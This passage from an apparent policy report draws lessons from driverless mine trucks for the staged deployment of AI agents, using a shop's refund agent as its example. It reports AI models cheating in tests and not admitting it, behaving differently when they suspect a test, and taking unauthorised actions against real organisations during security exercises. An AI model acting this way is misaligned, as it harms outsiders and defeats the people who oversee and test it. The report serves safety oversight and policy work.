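| Starting small, with written conditions for expansion | With changes |
| Retesting after every update | Yes |
| Keeping the software's map in step with the ground | With changes |
| Showing people the next move and the mode | With changes |
| Limiting how many machines one person supervises | No |
| Treating recovery after a stop as a hazard | Yes |
| Reporting near misses | With changes |
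| Dividing duties between supplier and operator | With changes |
| Training everyone affected | For staff, but not for the public |

### Starting small

Mines expand driverless haulage by adding trucks or letting them drive in more of the pit. A company can expand an AI agent's work in similar ways, and it can also let the agent do more without approval.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the level as a design choice, separate from the agent's ability, so even a very capable agent may have to ask before every action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar scale, which this report applies to the online shop's refund agent.

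| Level | What the agent may do | Refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A0 | Observe | Watches requests arrive |
| A1 | Analyse and propose | Drafts a refund for an employee to make |
| A2 | Act once a person approves | Pays after an employee agrees |
| A3 | Act alone within limits | Pays up to $50 by itself |
| A4 | Also delegate to other agents | Passes some cases to a second agent |

A trial in which the agent pays 50 real customers by itself starts at level A3. The shop could instead start those customers at A1 and move up one level at a time. If it changed the level and the number of customers at the same time, it would struggle to tell which change had caused a new problem.

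Anthropic widened the limits of its coding agent, Claude Code, in stages. The agent edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and by default it used to ask the user for approval first. In "auto mode", a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the actions instead. *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the change took effect for individual and team plans on 14 August. Anthropic kept auto mode optional on the enterprise plan and cloud platforms to give administrators time to review it, and planned to make it the default there within a month.

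As Vonk describes it, that plan set a time for the next stage but did not include a safety result that would delay it. Mines have a similar weakness, since Western Australia's code of practice doesn't set a minimum record that a small fleet must achieve before it grows. AI companies should therefore start small, as mines do, but set stricter conditions for expansion.

Those conditions should separate easy tasks from hard ones. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) measures an agent's success rate at each level of task complexity. Suppose the refund agent gets 99.9% of single-item refunds right but only 95% of those involving several parcels. If nine in ten requests are for single items, its average is 99.4%, which hides the weakness. The shop could give the agent more single-item refunds and leave the rest to employees.

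The limits should also be able to shrink. Christensen and colleagues propose a method in which recorded good cases define where a system may work. If a known bad case falls inside that domain, the method reduces the reach of the good case that contributes most, and repeats this until the bad case is outside. New data can later widen the domain again.

Regulators can supervise an early stage themselves, for example in a regulatory sandbox, where a company tries out a product for a limited time. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires member states to set up AI sandboxes. It also lets companies test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, normally for up to six months. The people involved generally have to consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The time limit works like the temporary authorisation for the first trucks at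 Escondida.

### How many clean tasks are enough?

By the rule of three, 300 tasks without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. At 10,000 tasks a day, that would mean 100 failures a day. The shop would need 30,000 tasks without a failure to be 95% confident of no more than one failure a day.

Suppose an agent handles v tasks a day and the company wants to multiply that by g. Keeping the upper limit at one failure a day takes 3gv clean tasks, so the number of days needed at the current volume is:

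3gv / v = 3g

| Expansion | Clean days needed first |
| --- | --- |
| Double | 6 |
| Tenfold | 30 |
| From 50 tasks a day to 10,000 in one step | 600 |

Small steps are much faster overall, because evidence accumulates faster at each stage. Eight doublings would take the agent from 50 tasks a day to 12,800 in 48 days. This schedule assumes no failures, so to keep to it the agent would have to fail considerably less often than the limit allows.

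The company also has to decide in advance what happens after a failure. An agent that fails 1% of its tasks has about a 5% chance of completing a batch of 300 without a failure. If the company starts a new batch after each failed one, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least one batch in ten.

A task can also look clean when it isn't. When the UK AI Security Institute tested models for cheating (reaching a goal by unintended or unauthorised means), it found that every model tried to cheat and that models didn't reliably admit it when asked. If the shop's checks catch only half of all failures, the true failure rate could still be 2% after 300 apparently clean tasks.

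Even a correct count is a reliable guide to later tasks only if they resemble the earlier ones. Suppose the agent fails on a fifth of dishonest requests and never on honest ones. If 1% of requests in the trial are dishonest, 300 requests will include about three dishonest ones, and there is a 51% chance the agent handles all three correctly. If the share rises to 10% once the shop opens the agent to everyone, the agent will fail on 2% of requests, or 200 a day.

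### Agents that suspect a test

Unlike a truck's brakes, an AI agent may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. In 96% of runs of a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026).

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal state to look for cases where awareness of a test affected its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that this awareness appeared to shape a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. Anthropic said little about how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

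*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a related model, using a task designed to tempt models into taking a shortcut. Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts fell from 34% to 7% when one line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The result is tentative and comes from one artificial task. If the refund agent had the same fivefold gap between tests and real work, its 300 clean test tasks would be compatible with about 500 failures a day instead of 100.

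Agents can also do worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this in all six models they compared at OpenAI. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved its results in opposite directions.

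These studies show that a failure rate from a test may not apply to real work, though they don't show that agents generally hide bad behaviour during tests. The rule of three assumes that the rate does apply, so cases from the shop's real customers are better evidence than the same number of invented ones. At A1, the agent could draft answers to real requests while an employee still made every payment.

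### Retesting after updates

Mines test software updates before installing them, and AI companies and their customers should do the same.

Outside testers can't do all of this work. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that fast development and rising computing costs were making it harder for researchers to evaluate frontier models. Devitt and colleagues foresaw a similar problem with robots in 2021, arguing that frequent updates would make slow certification impractical. They suggested automated checks that run continuously.

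The shop could automate much of its retesting by running 10,000 past requests through the old and new models. If the two disagreed on 150 of them, an employee could read those cases in a day or two. The comparison would miss mistakes that both models make, but would reveal most changes in how the agent judges a claim.

The tests may need replacing too. In peralice's experiment, the line about a benchmark barely affected Fable 5.1, which took shortcuts in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. A test that worked reasonably well on that version could have given a misleading result for the next version.

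An update can also change how much an agent does without asking. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode unless someone has chosen another mode. A company that tested the agent with manual approval would need to check this setting after updating.

### When the agent's picture of the world is wrong

A driverless truck can enter a closed work area if nobody has marked the closure on its map. An AI agent's instructions can also be wrong about its environment. In the four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems, the instructions wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access.

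Correcting the description may not be enough. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise and deliberately left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how, in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it stated, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

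A mine can correct a truck's map and expect the truck to follow it, but an AI agent can have accurate information and still act on a false assumption. To adapt this practice, the company needs a boundary that holds regardless of what the agent concludes. Someone should test that boundary before each trial, as a mine surveys a new road before releasing it to the trucks.

### Showing people the next move and the mode

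Drivers near driverless trucks can see each truck's permission line on a screen, but some have misread or missed it. Permission prompts in Claude Code have a similar purpose. They show the user the next command before it runs. In March 2026 users were approving 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading closely.

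Anthropic then measured how well people catch a bad command. 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese financial news report, describes how the company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding tasks. Midway through each session, one prompt showed an obviously dangerous command, though approving it did no harm.

The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after more than 50 prompts.

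Asking someone to approve every command is a weak safeguard. The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own files, and Anthropic sells the product it was testing, but the gap is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

Showing people a whole plan may work better than asking them to approve each action. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans over taste rather than safety, but they seem to have been reading them. An employee overseeing the refund agent could review a new rule for handling broken lamps more carefully than 500 separate lamp refunds.

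Mode indicators, such as the lights on driverless trucks, carry over well. Claude Code has one in some of its interfaces, and it is useful because a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. But only the user sees it, whereas anyone near a truck can see its lights. The shop should also show its payments staff whether the refund agent is drafting, paying or suspended.

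### How many agents can one person supervise?

Mines have no proven limit on trucks per controller, and one mine's figure of 25 trucks would be meaningless for software. One AI agent can take hundreds of steps in the time a truck needs for one trip, while another may work for a long time without needing help.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that users' longest unsupervised sessions with the agent had passed 40 minutes. Experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often, so they were still watching.

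A person can still supervise many agents by checking a sample of their finished work. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 cases a day and an employee checks 200 of them, or 2%, at random. With 100 failures a day, the sample would contain two on average and have only a 13% chance of containing none. The employee would probably notice the problem within a day or two, but about 98 of the 100 wrong payments would go unseen each day.

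Companies need something faster to stop individual mistakes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers commonly use one AI agent to check another's actions and written reasoning, but that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. An automatic monitor is worth having, but the shop should keep its $500 daily limit on refunds, which works even if the monitor misses something.

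### Restarting after a stop

The driverless trucks that moved while operators were boarding them had stopped safely, then started again at the wrong moment, and so had the truck that reversed at Goonyella. The practice of treating a restart as a hazard applies to AI agents almost unchanged.

After its July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how AISI designs them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had made these changes and could resume most of the work. This is a good example of written conditions for a restart, although AISI judged for itself whether it had met them.

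Everyday failures need a simpler rule. The Department of Mines and Petroleum suggests considering restricted operating modes after some less serious events. For example, after a payment service outage, the refund agent could go back to drafting refunds until an employee has checked which waiting requests people have already settled by hand.

### Reporting near misses

A near miss at a mine can go unreported, while an AI company can record an incident and still not notice it among the many records of its agents' actions.

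In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three of the four incidents involving outside systems, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, which happened in January and came to light only in August. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan of these picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding any other cases as serious.

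The practice carries over, but companies need to search their records regularly instead of waiting for someone to report a problem. The refund service could flag every blocked payment and every attempt to reach an unknown system, and an employee could review the unusual ones each week.

The law mostly concentrates on serious harm. The table gives the main duties as enacted.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
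| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or sooner for deaths and some other cases |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
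| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incidents involving the largest developers' frontier models | 72 hours |

The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. They probably wouldn't cover an AI agent that handles a shop's refunds anyway.

California's law comes closest to covering near misses, because a developer may have to report a model that deceives it to get around controls before anyone is hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that tried and failed to enter another company's systems would usually fall outside all of these reporting duties.

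Western Australia's 2015 code is a better model. It treats a truck's failure to stop on command as reportable, even if the truck hits nothing. Regulators could apply the same rule to AI agents that keep working after someone tells them to stop, or that gain access to a system outside their limits.

### Dividing duties

The EU AI Act divides duties for high-risk AI much as the 2015 code does for driverless trucks. The provider must design and document the system, and the deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents to the provider.

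An agent often involves more companies than a truck does. One may supply the model, another the software around it and a third the payment service, while the shop decides what the agent may do. In all four incidents Anthropic disclosed, its models were running in test environments built by the same outside partner. Anthropic and the partner both had a reason to check the internet connection, but a wrong setting still got through.

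The shop and its suppliers should keep a written list that names one company for each task, such as testing the internet connection, approving a new model or switching the agent off. A supplier that can change the model remotely should have to announce changes early enough for its customers to retest.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify how autonomously an agent behaves. Certification could help a shop compare products, but an agent would need a new certificate whenever a new model changed its behaviour.

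### Training people who work with agents, and people who don't

A mine can require everyone on site to take a course. The code recommends teaching them how to recognise a machine that isn't working as intended, how to report an incident, and what to do in an emergency. A company can teach its staff the same things about an AI agent.

People who use these agents need some training. 华尔街见闻 reports that 62% of Claude Code's users had switched off its permission checks at some point or told it to stop asking about commands. Some probably had good reasons, but others may not have understood how much they were allowing.

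Training doesn't work for outsiders. The people Mythos 5 targeted in July weren't part of AISI's exercise and had no reason to expect it. The shop's customers won't have any training when they ask for a refund either. To protect them, the company has to rely on safeguards that require no prior knowledge, such as reversible payments and an easy way to reach an employee.

### The case against staging

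Competition encourages companies to widen an agent's limits early, because a software company that waits can lose its customers within months. Mine managers are also under pressure to cut trials short, but a rival mine can't take their ore in the meantime.

Users also push for fewer limits. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Of those users, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were almost as permissive. If an early stage is too restrictive, people may remove the safeguards themselves. Staging therefore works best if the limited version is still convenient to use, or if users can't switch off the limits, as in the refund service.

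Delay also does harm when the new system is safer than the old one. Anthropic searched sessions flagged by its safety monitoring for seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't clearly asked for. These appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups may have been doing different work, so auto mode may not explain the whole difference. But if it explains even half, another year of manual approval would have caused avoidable harm.

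This is a good argument against long stages, but a weaker one against short ones. By doubling, the company can grow from 50 tasks a day to more than 10,000 in 48 clean days, and customers get some of the benefit throughout. The company can also move faster where mistakes are easy to reverse, and keep the slower schedule for actions such as sending personal data.

The hardest objection to answer is that narrow trials reveal little about wide use. A small fleet of trucks may not show rare faults. Similarly, fifty volunteers won't include many fraudsters, and a few months won't include every kind of outage. Adding more volunteers wouldn't help much, because they would be the same kind of customer. The shop would learn more by changing one thing at each stage, such as letting in customers who didn't volunteer while keeping the $500 daily limit. There would still be some surprises, but they would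 cost at most $500 a day in refunds.

A narrow trial limits harm only if the system being tested can't reach anything outside it. The incidents at AISI and Anthropic happened because agents could reach the real internet during tests, before or apart from any wider release. Axios describes another case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. Mines close off an area before they test the first truck, and an AI company that doesn't isolate its agents in a similar way can harm outsiders before its first stage has officially begun.
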